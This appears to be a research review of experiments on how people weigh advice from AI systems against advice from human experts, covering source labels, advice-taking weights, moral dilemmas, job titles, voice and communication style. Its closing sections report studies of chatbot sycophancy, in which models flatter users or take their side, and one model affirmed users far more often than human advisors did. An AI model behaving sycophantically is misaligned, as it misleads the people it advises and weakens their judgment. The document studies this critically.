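Meincke and colleagues tested how labels affect people's choice of legal and ethical advice by presenting the same answers with their sources shown or hidden. In their main experiment, one group read only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather hear from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4 percent of the dilemmas. Among people who read an answer from each, 46.8 percent of choices went to the AI's answer when the sources were shown, and 53.7 percent when they were hidden.

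The rise from 27.4 to 46.8 percent may not reflect a change in attitude, because the two groups answered different questions. The first chose whom to ask, while the second chose which answer was more useful. Someone could find the AI's answer more useful and still want to talk to a human. The effect of disclosure is clearer, because people answered the same question whether or not they saw who wrote each answer. Disclosure lowered the AI's share by about 7 percentage points.

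For four of the 20 dilemmas, including one about moving unattended beach gear, people were less inclined to choose the AI after reading its advice. Meincke and colleagues noticed that Appiah had given clear instructions in these cases, whereas the AI's advice was more abstract. People may want an expert to give a definite answer, at least when the matter is simple.

The table shows average ratings of the same advice with and without its author identified. The ratings of ethical advice measure usefulness and come from Meincke and colleagues' statistical model. The ratings of legal advice measure willingness to act on it and come from Schneiders and colleagues' first experiment, in which 50 people knew who wrote the advice and 50 did not.

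| Advice | Author hidden | Author shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, by ChatGPT (out of 9) | 7.23 | 7.42 | +0.19 |
| Legal, by lawyers (out of 9) | 6.74 | 7.30 | +0.56 |
| Ethical, by GPT-4 (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.90 | −0.15 |
| Ethical, by Appiah (out of 7) | 4.94 | 5.18 | +0.24 |

In both studies, the label raised people's opinion of the expert's advice more than it lowered their opinion of the AI's. Knowing that ChatGPT had written legal advice did not make people less willing to act on it, and the AI's loss in ethics was small enough to be due to chance.

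The financial experiment fits this pattern. Compared with no label, an expert label made the source seem more knowledgeable by about 0.23 standard deviations, and the advice seem clearer and more relevant by about 0.19. In a descriptive analysis, Kapadia and colleagues found that the expert label helped advice written in an AI's style the most. Readers thought this advice suited the situation better, and was better overall, with the expert label than with no label (d = 0.47 for both).

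If this pattern holds more widely, people treat AI advice much as they treat unlabelled advice, and view expert advice more favourably. The evidence is still thin. The legal study had only 50 people in each group, and they knew that an AI had written some of the answers, so they may have suspected that unlabelled answers came from an AI too. The medical experiments by Reis and colleagues and by Landrum and colleagues had no unlabelled version, so the clinician label could have made people view the advice more favourably, the AI label could have made them view it less favourably, or both.

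Readers can rate an AI's advice as highly as an expert's even if they regard the AI less highly as a source. When authors were hidden, readers preferred ChatGPT's text to the lawyers'. Showing who wrote each text brought the lawyers' advice roughly level with ChatGPT's. This suggests that ChatGPT's better-liked writing made up for its weaker reputation, so similar ratings with authors shown are not enough to conclude that people regard ChatGPT as a lawyer's equal.

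### Ratings and what people would do

Almost all of these results are ratings or stated intentions. Reis and colleagues also measured behaviour once, by offering participants a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. The link was saved by 19.3 percent of those who read the advice labelled as a physician's and 18.5 percent of those who read it labelled as a chatbot's. The difference was not statistically significant, even though participants had said they were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice.

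With 410 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. But if the AI label had reduced interest in the link as much as it reduced stated willingness to follow the advice, only about 12 percent of people shown that label would have saved the link, assuming interest is normally distributed. The label therefore seems to have affected what people said more than what they did. However, saving a link is a very small commitment, and people may want to try a medical chatbot out of curiosity without intending to act on its advice.

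Osborne and Bailey suggest that people may say they would not follow an AI's advice, then grudgingly follow it because it is good. People might also say they would follow advice and then not do so, since praising it is easy and following it may be expensive or frightening. The participants also had little at stake, because they were judging advice for a patient in a story or imagining themselves in the patient's place.

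The experiments also made every source equally easy to consult, but the woman with the mole may have to choose between asking a chatbot tonight and seeing a dermatologist in three weeks. She could consider the dermatologist far more credible and still act on the chatbot's answer because it is the only one she has.

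## Experiments that measure how far advice changes people's answers

To measure influence directly, researchers ask a question, show people some advice and let them answer again.

### First answer, advice, final answer

Psychologists call this design a judge-advisor system. The participant is the judge, who makes the decision, and the advisor can only suggest. *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* describes a simple version. Participants rated how trustworthy a face seemed, from 0 to 100. They then saw a suggested rating, without being told that it was the average from 199 people in an earlier study, and gave a revised one.

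When the answers are numbers, researchers calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, hears a suggestion of 140 and settles on 120. She has moved 20 of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it. Logg and colleagues and Hou and Jung reported weights of this kind for their different sources of advice.

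The formula works badly when the advice is close to the first answer, because a trivial revision then produces a very large weight. Researchers therefore leave out cases where the gap is small and cap extreme values, and these choices can change the result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts for an imaginary city, such as the number of applications to a grant programme. One calculation counted rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the first forecast, and gave weights of 0.65 for the city's own AI system, 0.55 for an outside AI assistant and 0.55 for a human expert. Averaging the weights person by person put the expert first, with weights of 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44 respectively.

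Very different behaviour can also produce the same average weight. If the average is 0.5, everyone may have moved halfway to the advice, or half the people may have adopted it while the rest ignored it. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, therefore analysed separately whether people moved at all and how far they moved. People were more likely to move when the advice was far from their first answer, but those who did move gave it less weight.

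When a question has only two answers, people can't move partway toward the advice, so researchers report how often they switch when the advice conflicts with their first answer. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, participants saw advice only when it differed from their first decision. A switching rate of 58 percent is not equivalent to a weight of 0.58 on the advice, because someone who trusts herself slightly more than the advisor may never switch, even if the advice has left her much less sure.

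### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Long before chatbots, researchers were asking whether people give algorithms less weight than they deserve. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called one such pattern algorithm aversion. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarises their finding that people who see an algorithm make a mistake discount its advice, even when it outperforms humans. The explanation in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* is that people expect machines to be perfect, so they take one error as a sign that the whole system is faulty, but they blame a person's error on circumstances.

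Logg and colleagues reported the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because Dietvorst and colleagues studied what people do after watching an algorithm fail, whereas the people who guessed a stranger's weight for Logg and colleagues knew only that the advice came from an algorithm.

Later studies found that the task matters too. Fu and Hanaki cite work by Castelo and colleagues (2019) in which people avoided algorithms more on subjective tasks than on objective ones. A review of 120 articles, *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), describes an experiment by Hertz in which people chose a human advisor to identify the emotion in a photograph and an AI to do arithmetic. Some studies have found no preference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) plots data that Vodrahalli and colleagues published in 2022, in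 which people revised their beliefs in much the same way whether the advice was labeled human or AI.

In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answer. Participants in a judge-advisor experiment can always adjust the advice, so these experiments may show people at their most receptive. They are weaker evidence about settings where someone must either accept a machine's decision or refuse it.

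### ChatGPT's supposed advice on populations

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested whether people follow a chatbot more when they believe it has a mind. In July and August 2024, 410 American adults answered 40 questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. These choices actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and 62.48 percent were correct.

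The advice conflicted with the first answer on 38.57 percent of trials, and participants switched on 58.30 percent of these. Their accuracy was 62.70 percent before the advice and 63.08 percent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advice was about as accurate as the participants, so each was right on roughly half of the trials where they disagreed, and there was no general reason to prefer the answer attributed to ChatGPT. Participants who happened to get better advice did not follow it more, which is not very surprising because they received no feedback on which answers were correct.

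Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states. The ratings fell into two groups. Intelligence, which included memory, knowledge, reasoning and planning, averaged 59. Experience, which included happiness, fear and guilt, averaged 12. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence switched more often, by roughly 3 percentage points for every 10 points on the scale. People who credited it with more feelings switched slightly less often.

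Participants also rated ChatGPT's consciousness, and about 43 percent gave the lowest possible score. Those who gave higher scores tended to say they trusted ChatGPT's advice more in general (r = 0.25), but they did not switch more often. If anything, they switched slightly less (r = −0.10). Measuring only stated trust would therefore have suggested that believing ChatGPT is conscious makes people more receptive to its advice, but their choices did not show this.

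Colombatto and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis of the use of companion apps such as Replika. More frequent users of these apps thought ChatGPT was more conscious but took less of its advice. People who see a chatbot as somebody evidently do not always rely more on its answers.

These results are evidence against the social explanation that people follow ChatGPT's advice because it seems like a person with an inner life. If that were so, those who attributed feelings to it should have followed its advice more. The results are much weaker evidence against CASA, which holds that people respond socially to machines without having any particular belief about their minds.

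The link with intelligence fits the simpler idea that people follow advice they expect to be accurate. But it is a correlation, and enthusiasm for AI could make people both rate ChatGPT as intelligent and accept its answers. About half the participants gave their ratings after the quiz, so some may have inferred that ChatGPT was intelligent from how often they had followed it. The average ratings were similar whether people gave them before or after the quiz, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

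The experiment doesn't show that people treated ChatGPT as an expert, because it had no human advisor for comparison. Participants might have switched answers more or less often on advice from a stranger or a geographer.

The task probably matters as well, because feelings don't help an adviser compare Colombia with Germany. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion may matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health. In Hermann and Alberhasky's study of couples, perceived care mattered more than perceived competence, which is consistent with this suggestion.

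### An algorithm against another participant

In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) compared the influence of human and computer advice. They had 52 people look at pairs of grainy images and decide which one contained a faint striped pattern. Each participant then saw an advisor's choice and could switch. The advisor was described as "another participant" in half the trials and as a computer algorithm built and trained for the task in the other half. The same procedure generated both advisors' choices, so they were equally accurate.

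Participants switched answers on 29.51 percent of the trials where the advice conflicted with their first choice. They switched more often when the image was hard and when their first choice was wrong. The reported coefficient implies that the odds of switching were about four times as high when the advice came from the algorithm as when it came from the other participant.

The remaining experiments in the set suggest why. In most of them, people watched a human and a machine make choices and judged how confident each seemed. They thought the machine was more confident even when it behaved identically to the human, whether the task was spotting patterns (54 against 46 out of 100 in the first experiment) or comparing populations (63 against 59). When the task was to name the emotion on a face, they judged the two equally confident overall. These results are roughly what one would expect if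 people were using the machine heuristic.

Colombatto and Fleming then tested whether beliefs about accuracy could produce this effect. Participants watched two algorithms, one correct 79 percent of the time and the other 54 percent. In a second phase the algorithms performed equally well, but people still judged the one that had been more accurate to be more confident. Expecting a source to be accurate therefore changes how people interpret what it does. Participants received no advice in this experiment, and the experiment on advice did not vary beliefs about accuracy, so the results don't show that the same expectation made people switch for the algorithm.

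It is also reasonable to prefer an algorithm trained for a task to a stranger who has done it once. A fairer comparison would have used someone with years of practice at finding faint patterns, which is close to what a radiologist does.

### Radiologists against AI

Radiologists appear in one of the two experiments in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025). Members of the public looked at X-rays of arms, legs, hands and feet, some of them broken. Each image had a verdict above it, such as "AI: Fractured", and participants pressed a key to agree or disagree. They had to respond quickly and did not first give an answer of their own, so the experiment measured how often they agreed with each source.

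In the first experiment, 46 people saw verdicts from an AI and from other participants. They agreed with both about equally often but took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI. In the second, another 46 people saw verdicts from an AI and from trained radiologists. They were again slower to respond to the AI, by 47 milliseconds. They also agreed slightly less often with correct AI verdicts that a bone was intact (88 percent, against 92 percent for the radiologists). For images that showed a fracture, agreement did not differ significantly.

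Van Maanen and colleagues explain the delay with a model in which people gather evidence for agreeing and for disagreeing until one side reaches a threshold. In the first experiment, people seemed to set a higher threshold for the AI's verdicts but to gather evidence at the same speed. Van Maanen and colleagues conclude that people are more cautious with AI advice but do not see it as less reliable. The second experiment supports this conclusion less firmly. The estimated probability that people set a higher threshold for AI was between 70 and 83 percent for three of the four kinds of decision, and 31 percent for the fourth.

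Participants' agreement depended far more on whether the advice was correct than on who gave it. In the second experiment, they agreed with 84 percent of correct verdicts and 22 percent of incorrect ones. The researchers had picked the fractures that were easiest to see, so participants could mostly judge for themselves. The advice was also correct only 60 percent of the time, which would have given anyone who noticed good reason to stop treating the "radiologists" as experts.

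The small gap is therefore weak evidence that people regard AI as nearly equal to a specialist. To test this, researchers would need images that laypeople cannot interpret and advice as good as a radiologist's. The woman with the mole is in the same position as those laypeople, because she can see that it has darkened but doesn't know what that means.

### Moral advice

A machine's advice can influence people's judgment even on moral questions, which have no answer to look up. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found this in an early experiment with ChatGPT, reported in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It gave arguments for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others.

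They then gave these answers to people who faced one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Some participants learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others thought it came from a "moral advisor". Participants did not answer before seeing the advice, so its influence is the difference between the answers of people who received opposite recommendations.

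The advice reversed the majority view in the bridge version. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) give the percentages from that experiment and from a follow-up they ran in May 2023 with 1,269 people. Half the participants in the follow-up saw the recommendation without any supporting argument. The table shows the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

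| Experiment and advice | Advisor | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, with reasons | Moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| First, with reasons | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| Follow-up, with reasons | Moral advisor | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Follow-up, with reasons | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| Follow-up, without reasons | Moral advisor | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| Follow-up, without reasons | ChatGPT | 77% | 23% | 54 |

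ChatGPT clearly had a large influence, but the human moral advisor may have had somewhat more. The gap was larger for the moral advisor in all three comparisons, and the difference in the first experiment only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Krügel and colleagues' conclusion that the source made almost no difference therefore seems a little too strong.

The first experiment's sample is also a weakness, because Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the advisor and the advice. They had planned this in advance, but people who pay close attention to advice may also be easier to influence with it.

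Participants did not seem to notice the effect. In the first experiment, 80 percent said they would have made the same judgment without advice, yet these judgments differed according to the advice they had read. Only 67 percent thought the other participants would have made the same judgment without the advice.

In the follow-up, advice that came with reasons was no more influential than advice without them, so ChatGPT had not persuaded people with good arguments. Among those who followed the advice, people advised by ChatGPT rated their advisor's moral authority lower than people advised by the moral advisor did (2.79 against 3.19 out of 6, when the advice came with reasons). But they found the advice itself more plausible (4.31 against 3.79), although the words were the same. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people first accepted the advice and then looked for a justification, which was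 the advisor's authority if the advisor was human and the advice's plausibility if it was ChatGPT.

On their account, people find dilemmas unpleasant and welcome anything that settles them. If so, following ChatGPT's moral advice has little to do with treating it as an expert. People might follow a coin toss nearly as often, but neither experiment tested this.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, extended this work with 1,814 people in Japan. The human source was now explicitly an expert in morality, economics or medicine, and a smaller group from an earlier study had answered the same questions without advice. Advice from ChatGPT and from the expert both changed people's answers on the track-switching dilemma. Neither changed answers on the bridge dilemma, where Krügel and colleagues had found large effects. Ikeda suggests that advice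 has less influence on decisions that rest on strong negative emotions.

The other two questions were more practical. In one, people chose between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30, and advice from both the expert and ChatGPT influenced their choice. In the other, they chose between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year. The expert's advice swayed people toward either option, but ChatGPT's had no reliable effect when it recommended taking the money now. This may be a real limit on ChatGPT's influence, but finding a significant effect for one source and not the other does not establish that their effects differ.

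Stated trust in AI did not predict who followed the advice. People who generally find decisions difficult and worry about getting them wrong were more open to influence from both sources, which fits Krügel and colleagues' idea that advice offers relief.

*Robots in the moral loop* found a similar pattern among military cadets, who did give an answer before receiving advice. After an advisor recommended minimising the total number of deaths, their median judgment moved from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, whether the advisor was a human or a robot.

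All these decisions were hypothetical. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reviews experiments with money at stake, which have had mixed results. Leib and colleagues found that advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI. In Babin and Chauhan's economic games, people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after receiving it.

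By the time of the follow-up paper, ChatGPT had begun to recognise the trolley problem and decline to take sides. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* later found that its advice on both dilemmas had shifted from one version to the next towards sacrificing one person to save five. Inconsistent advice pushes users in different directions, but a consistent model with the same influence would push them all the same way.

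### Advice from a working language model

In most of these experiments, researchers fixed the advice beforehand, which leaves out much of what a chatbot does. Using a model's real answers creates a different problem. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* points out that human and AI judgments often differ, so people who seem to be responding to the source of the advice may be responding to differences in its content.

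*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (2023) reports an early experiment in which a GPT model advised 118 students on 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects. Some students thought the advice came from an "AI chatbot" and others from a human "expert", but the label made no significant difference to how much weight they gave it. Adding a written justification made no significant difference either, as in the moral follow-up. Students relied on the advice more when they did not know the subject.

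Fu and Hanaki's experiment compared advice from a language model with advice from laypeople and experts. Students in Osaka read news articles that mixed human writing with text from GPT-2, an early language model, and estimated how much of each article a human had written. They then saw an estimate from GPT-4, fellow students or linguists, and could revise their own.

The students gave more weight to GPT-4 and to the linguists than to their peers. The linguists had less influence than GPT-4 had in the main experiment, but more than GPT-4 had in a later one. Fu and Hanaki think that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI writing may have changed between the two experiments.

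This is the clearest sign in these experiments that people can give a language model's judgment about as much weight as a specialist's. But the task is unusual, because many people would expect an AI to be good at recognising text from another AI, and few have any idea how good a linguist would be at it. The same students might rank the sources quite differently if asked whether a lease is fair or a lump is dangerous.

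The experiment with the city forecasts also did not show an advantage for the human expert, though the advice was scripted. The estimates were too imprecise to establish that the sources had equal influence. The 95 percent confidence interval was 0.37 to 0.71 for the expert's weight and 0.42 to 0.79 for the city AI's. Participants also saw the sources in the same order, with different forecasting problems for each source, so the weights may partly reflect the problems.

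Other experiments with working models had no human advisor. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), people chose how to invest a pension and then received a recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. Most moved in the recommended direction, but they still gave considerable weight to their first choice and often made changes the AI had not suggested. People treat advice from other people in much the same way.

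Much of what people ask chatbots for is open-ended, not a number or a choice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto (2025) had people write plans for events and measured reliance by how closely their text resembled the AI's. People asked for advice more when they were confident in the AI and less confident in themselves. Similar wording is a rough measure of influence, since two people planning a birthday party may independently think of a cake.

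In conversation, a model can also adapt its advice to the user, which makes influence harder to measure. In the donation experiment, participants stated their initial intentions before talking to ChatGPT-5.5 or another person. Even after accounting for these intentions, the researchers found no reliable difference between the two groups' final donations.

When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the possible prize of £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged less than £40. It affirmed what the user was doing in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the human advisors. An advisor that mostly agrees gives advice close to the person's first answer, which leaves almost nothing for the weight formula to measure. People's reluctance to change their answers therefore doesn't show that they would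 resist the model if it disagreed with them.

Advice can also influence people only if they see it. In one part of the city experiment, participants had to type in a code within a time limit to see the outside assistant's forecast. They obtained the forecast in 51 percent of rounds with four-character codes and 25 percent of rounds with ten-character codes, although the longer codes also came later in the game. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it.

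In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who had spent a week asking language models for advice said they were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking a friend (d = 0.62) or an expert on the subject (d = 0.66). This comfort may give chatbots an advantage over human experts, but it doesn't show that people defer to chatbots, and the week of practice may have contributed to it. Still, someone who asks a chatbot ten questions for every one she takes to a professional could end up following the chatbot's advice more often, even if she gives each answer less weight.

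## Experiments that make an AI sound or look like an expert

A company can give a chatbot a title, a voice or a friendly manner without adding to its expertise. Researchers have tested such cues on people who know the source is an AI. Their experiments build on the Stanford study in which a "News Television" sign improved people's opinion of the news.

A cue can raise people's opinion of an advisor without making them follow its advice more closely. Trusting an advisor more because of a cue can also be reasonable. A medical degree on the wall is evidence of a doctor's expertise, because degrees are hard to obtain, but a deep voice is not.

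### Job titles

Companies sell similar AI products under different titles. *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?* (Yanit, 2025) describes two therapy chatbots with nearly identical functions, one sold as a "coach" and the other as a "psychologist". Among medical chatbots, one company offers an "assistant" and another an "AI Doctor".

*Let me transfer you to our AI-based manager* (Jeon, 2022) reports three experiments on customer service. People found an "AI manager" more likeable, knowledgeable and trustworthy than an "AI representative", and were more inclined to buy the products it recommended. They also rated the AI manager above a human one. But a shop manager mainly has the power to settle complaints, and may know no more about running shoes than the sales staff. The handover may have helped too, because customers thought better of the AI manager when an AI representative had transferred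 them than when a human had.

Yanit tested whether the effect of an AI's title depends on how critical the task is. In a preliminary study, people rated managing a credit score as more critical (5.44 out of 7) than tutoring (4.98) or office tasks such as sending emails (4.54). In three further experiments with about 300 people each, participants read about an AI with a lower or a higher title and said how willing they would be to use it. The table shows how much the higher title changed their ratings, in standard deviations. The figures for competence and warmth combine several coefficients from the paper.

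| Titles compared | Willingness to use | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task assistant and task manager | +0.25 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Teaching assistant and teacher | +0.25 | +0.34 | +0.31 |
| Credit assistant and credit analyst | −0.21 | −0.14 | −0.22 |

The higher title helped with office work and tutoring but hurt with credit. Yanit argues that people feel vulnerable when the stakes are high, so they look for an ally and resent a machine that outranks them. A simpler explanation is that a "credit analyst" sounds like someone at the bank who decides whether you get a loan, while a "credit assistant" sounds like someone on your side. Each pair of titles appeared with only one task, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the stakes from that of the wording. The effects on willingness barely reached statistical significance, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.04.

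The titles "manager" and "teacher" raised ratings of the AI's warmth about as much as ratings of its competence. They seem to have improved people's whole impression of the AI, much as people thought the specialist television had a better picture. Yanit proposes that a higher title makes an AI seem more human and therefore more competent. However, the questionnaire measured humanlikeness partly by asking whether the AI was capable of thinking, which is close to asking whether it is competent, so the two ratings would probably have been correlated whatever the title did.

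Yanit expects the pattern for credit to hold in medicine, with patients preferring a "medical assistant" to a "doctor". None of the experiments tested this. Landrum and colleagues found that an "AI nurse" seemed no more credible than ChatGPT, which gives Yanit's prediction some support, although ChatGPT had the advantage of a familiar name.

Trusting a job title is reasonable if somebody controls who may use it. A person generally has to qualify before working as a doctor, but a company can call its chatbot whatever it likes, as the "coach" and the "psychologist" show. People who think an AI teacher is more competent than an AI teaching assistant may be applying a rule that works well for human staff but poorly for software.

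Yanit's participants read a description of the AI, in some cases with a picture of its screen, but received no advice from it. Their answers therefore show whether a title makes people want to try an AI, not whether they would follow its advice. If the woman with the mole found an app called "AI Dermatologist", the title might make her more likely to open it without affecting whether she believed its answer.

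### Voice and the word "I"

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 American adults a system's answers to 20 prewritten questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice speak them. Each answer began either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

The voice made the system seem slightly more human, by about 0.17 standard deviations judging from the reported test statistic. People who heard it also rated the answers as more accurate. The words were the same, and a synthetic voice is no evidence that they are true, so the higher ratings don't look like a reasonable inference about quality. They may not be a social response either, because people who hear an answer while reading it may take in more of it. Researchers could test this by comparing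 a humanlike voice with an obviously mechanical one that is just as easy to follow.

The word "I" had no overall effect on how human the system seemed or how accurate people found its answers, but it did affect two of the five topics. With "I", answers about medication seemed more accurate and less risky to rely on, while answers about careers seemed less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like a specialist when it gave detailed facts about drugs, but made its career advice sound subjective. If so, people may have discounted the career advice as one more opinion instead of treating it as a tool's output. However, Cohn and colleagues had not predicted this pattern, and they made many comparisons.

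Neither cue changed how trustworthy people found the system as a whole or, with one small exception concerning travel, whether they said they would check its answers against other sources. The question about checking comes closest to measuring deference, because people who defer to an expert do not usually look for a second source. A voice can evidently make an answer seem more accurate without making people more willing to accept it without checking.

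### Precise and supportive wording

*How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (Su, 2026), a student thesis at the University of Washington, compared a cue of competence with a cue of warmth. The 227 participants read a conversation between a chatbot and a woman named Anna, who asked either how to secure her Google account or whether to keep wearing a mask on the bus. The precise chatbot gave her a numbered list of steps, while the supportive one acknowledged her worries and asked what troubled her most before giving similar steps.

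Su measured cognitive trust, which is confidence in an advisor's competence and reliability, and affective trust, which is the feeling that the advisor cares. The supportive style raised affective trust by about 0.27 standard deviations. The precise style raised cognitive trust by about 0.23 standard deviations, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

Participants also said how likely they would be to follow the advice in Anna's place. Those with more cognitive trust said they were more likely to follow it, whether Anna's situation was risky or not. In the risky version of the Google story, for example, Anna was in her sixties and somebody had already tried to get into her account. Affective trust predicted willingness to follow the advice only when the risk was low. People may like a caring manner but disregard it when a mistake would have serious consequences.

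These links are correlations between answers on the same questionnaire, so they are weaker evidence than the effects of style. Someone who thought the advice was good would probably have called the chatbot competent and also said they would follow it. The advice, such as telling someone with a compromised account to change her password, was also uncontroversial, so most people could agree with it without trusting the chatbot much.

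Besides being warmer, the supportive reply was much longer, and it offered "general steps that people in a similar situation can do", while the precise one told Anna to "take the following steps". The precise chatbot may therefore have sounded more certain. A doctor can explain precisely why she does not know what a lump is, so a better experiment would vary precision and certainty independently.

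A chatbot can also give reasons in order to sound expert, but in the experiments on moral dilemmas and academic questions, people followed advice about as readily without reasons as with them.

### Agreement and praise

Sycophancy is agreeing with users too much or flattering them. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that it affects how competent an AI seems.

In two of the experiments, with about 800 people each, participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In one of these experiments, some replies were warm and informal and others were neutral. In the other, the researchers attributed the same replies to either a human or an AI. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows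 how the sycophantic replies changed people's answers, in points on seven-point scales (0 to 7 for trust).

| Measure | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the advisor's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the advisor's morality | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
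| Intention to use the advisor again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effect appeared in participants' messages to the other person in the dispute as well as in their ratings. Half of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had read a critical one.

The verdict in the replies changed how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm tone did not significantly change either.

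In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues instructed the sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group without advice, so agreement may have raised trust, or constant disapproval may have lowered it. They also cannot show that people follow an advisor who agrees with them more than they follow one who does not, because both chatbots may have influenced users, each in its own direction.

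It can be reasonable to trust an advisor more for agreeing with you. Suppose a woman is 80 percent sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question. She thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or useless (right half the time). A good chatbot would agree with her 74 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a useless one 50 percent of the time. If the chatbot agrees, the chance that it is good rises from 50 percent to about 60 percent (0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50)). If it disagrees, the chance falls to about 34 percent.

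This reasoning works only if the chatbot reaches its answer independently. If it would have agreed with the opposite answer too, its agreement is no evidence that she is right. Many people do not seem to suspect that a chatbot might do this. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot described it as "objective" and "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as those who talked to the critical one. In the experiment that varied the source, people who considered the advisor more objective were swayed more by its agreement. The belief that machines are impartial, which is part of the machine heuristic, could therefore make flattery from a machine more effective.

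Praise may make it obvious that a chatbot is trying to please. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. It either adopted the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and it either complimented the participant or remained neutral. The table shows how authentic participants found the chatbot on a seven-point scale.

| | Adopted the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
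|---|---|---|
| Paid compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Remained neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and a neutral one seem more authentic, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in each case. People may take agreement as an independent opinion when it comes without compliments, but as an attempt to please when it comes with them. The Stanford group's 1997 flattery experiments did not make this distinction, because their computer only gave feedback on a task and expressed no opinions that could change.

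The effect on trust is less certain. Sun and Wang found that people who thought the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more, and inferred from this correlation that compliments affect trust indirectly. Compliments also made the chatbot seem more like somebody present in the conversation, which was associated with greater trust, so praise may both raise and lower trust. The manipulation was also weak, since participants on average rated the complimentary chatbot at 4.97 and the neutral one at 4.81 for qualities such as warmth and politeness.

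### Whether a better-liked chatbot has more influence

Sun and Wang found no overall change in people's opinions of self-driving cars, but the chatbots may still have influenced individuals. A chatbot that agrees with everybody would make supporters more favourable and sceptics less so, and the two changes would cancel out in the average.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, avoided this problem by first asking people which way they were leaning. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. They made each decision either alone or after talking to a language model, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

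Even the ordinary model was sycophantic: it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than when they decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent had predicted that the model would drive people further apart. The model also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, on questions that had a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the model's information generally outweighed its flattery, which suggests that people took in what it told them.

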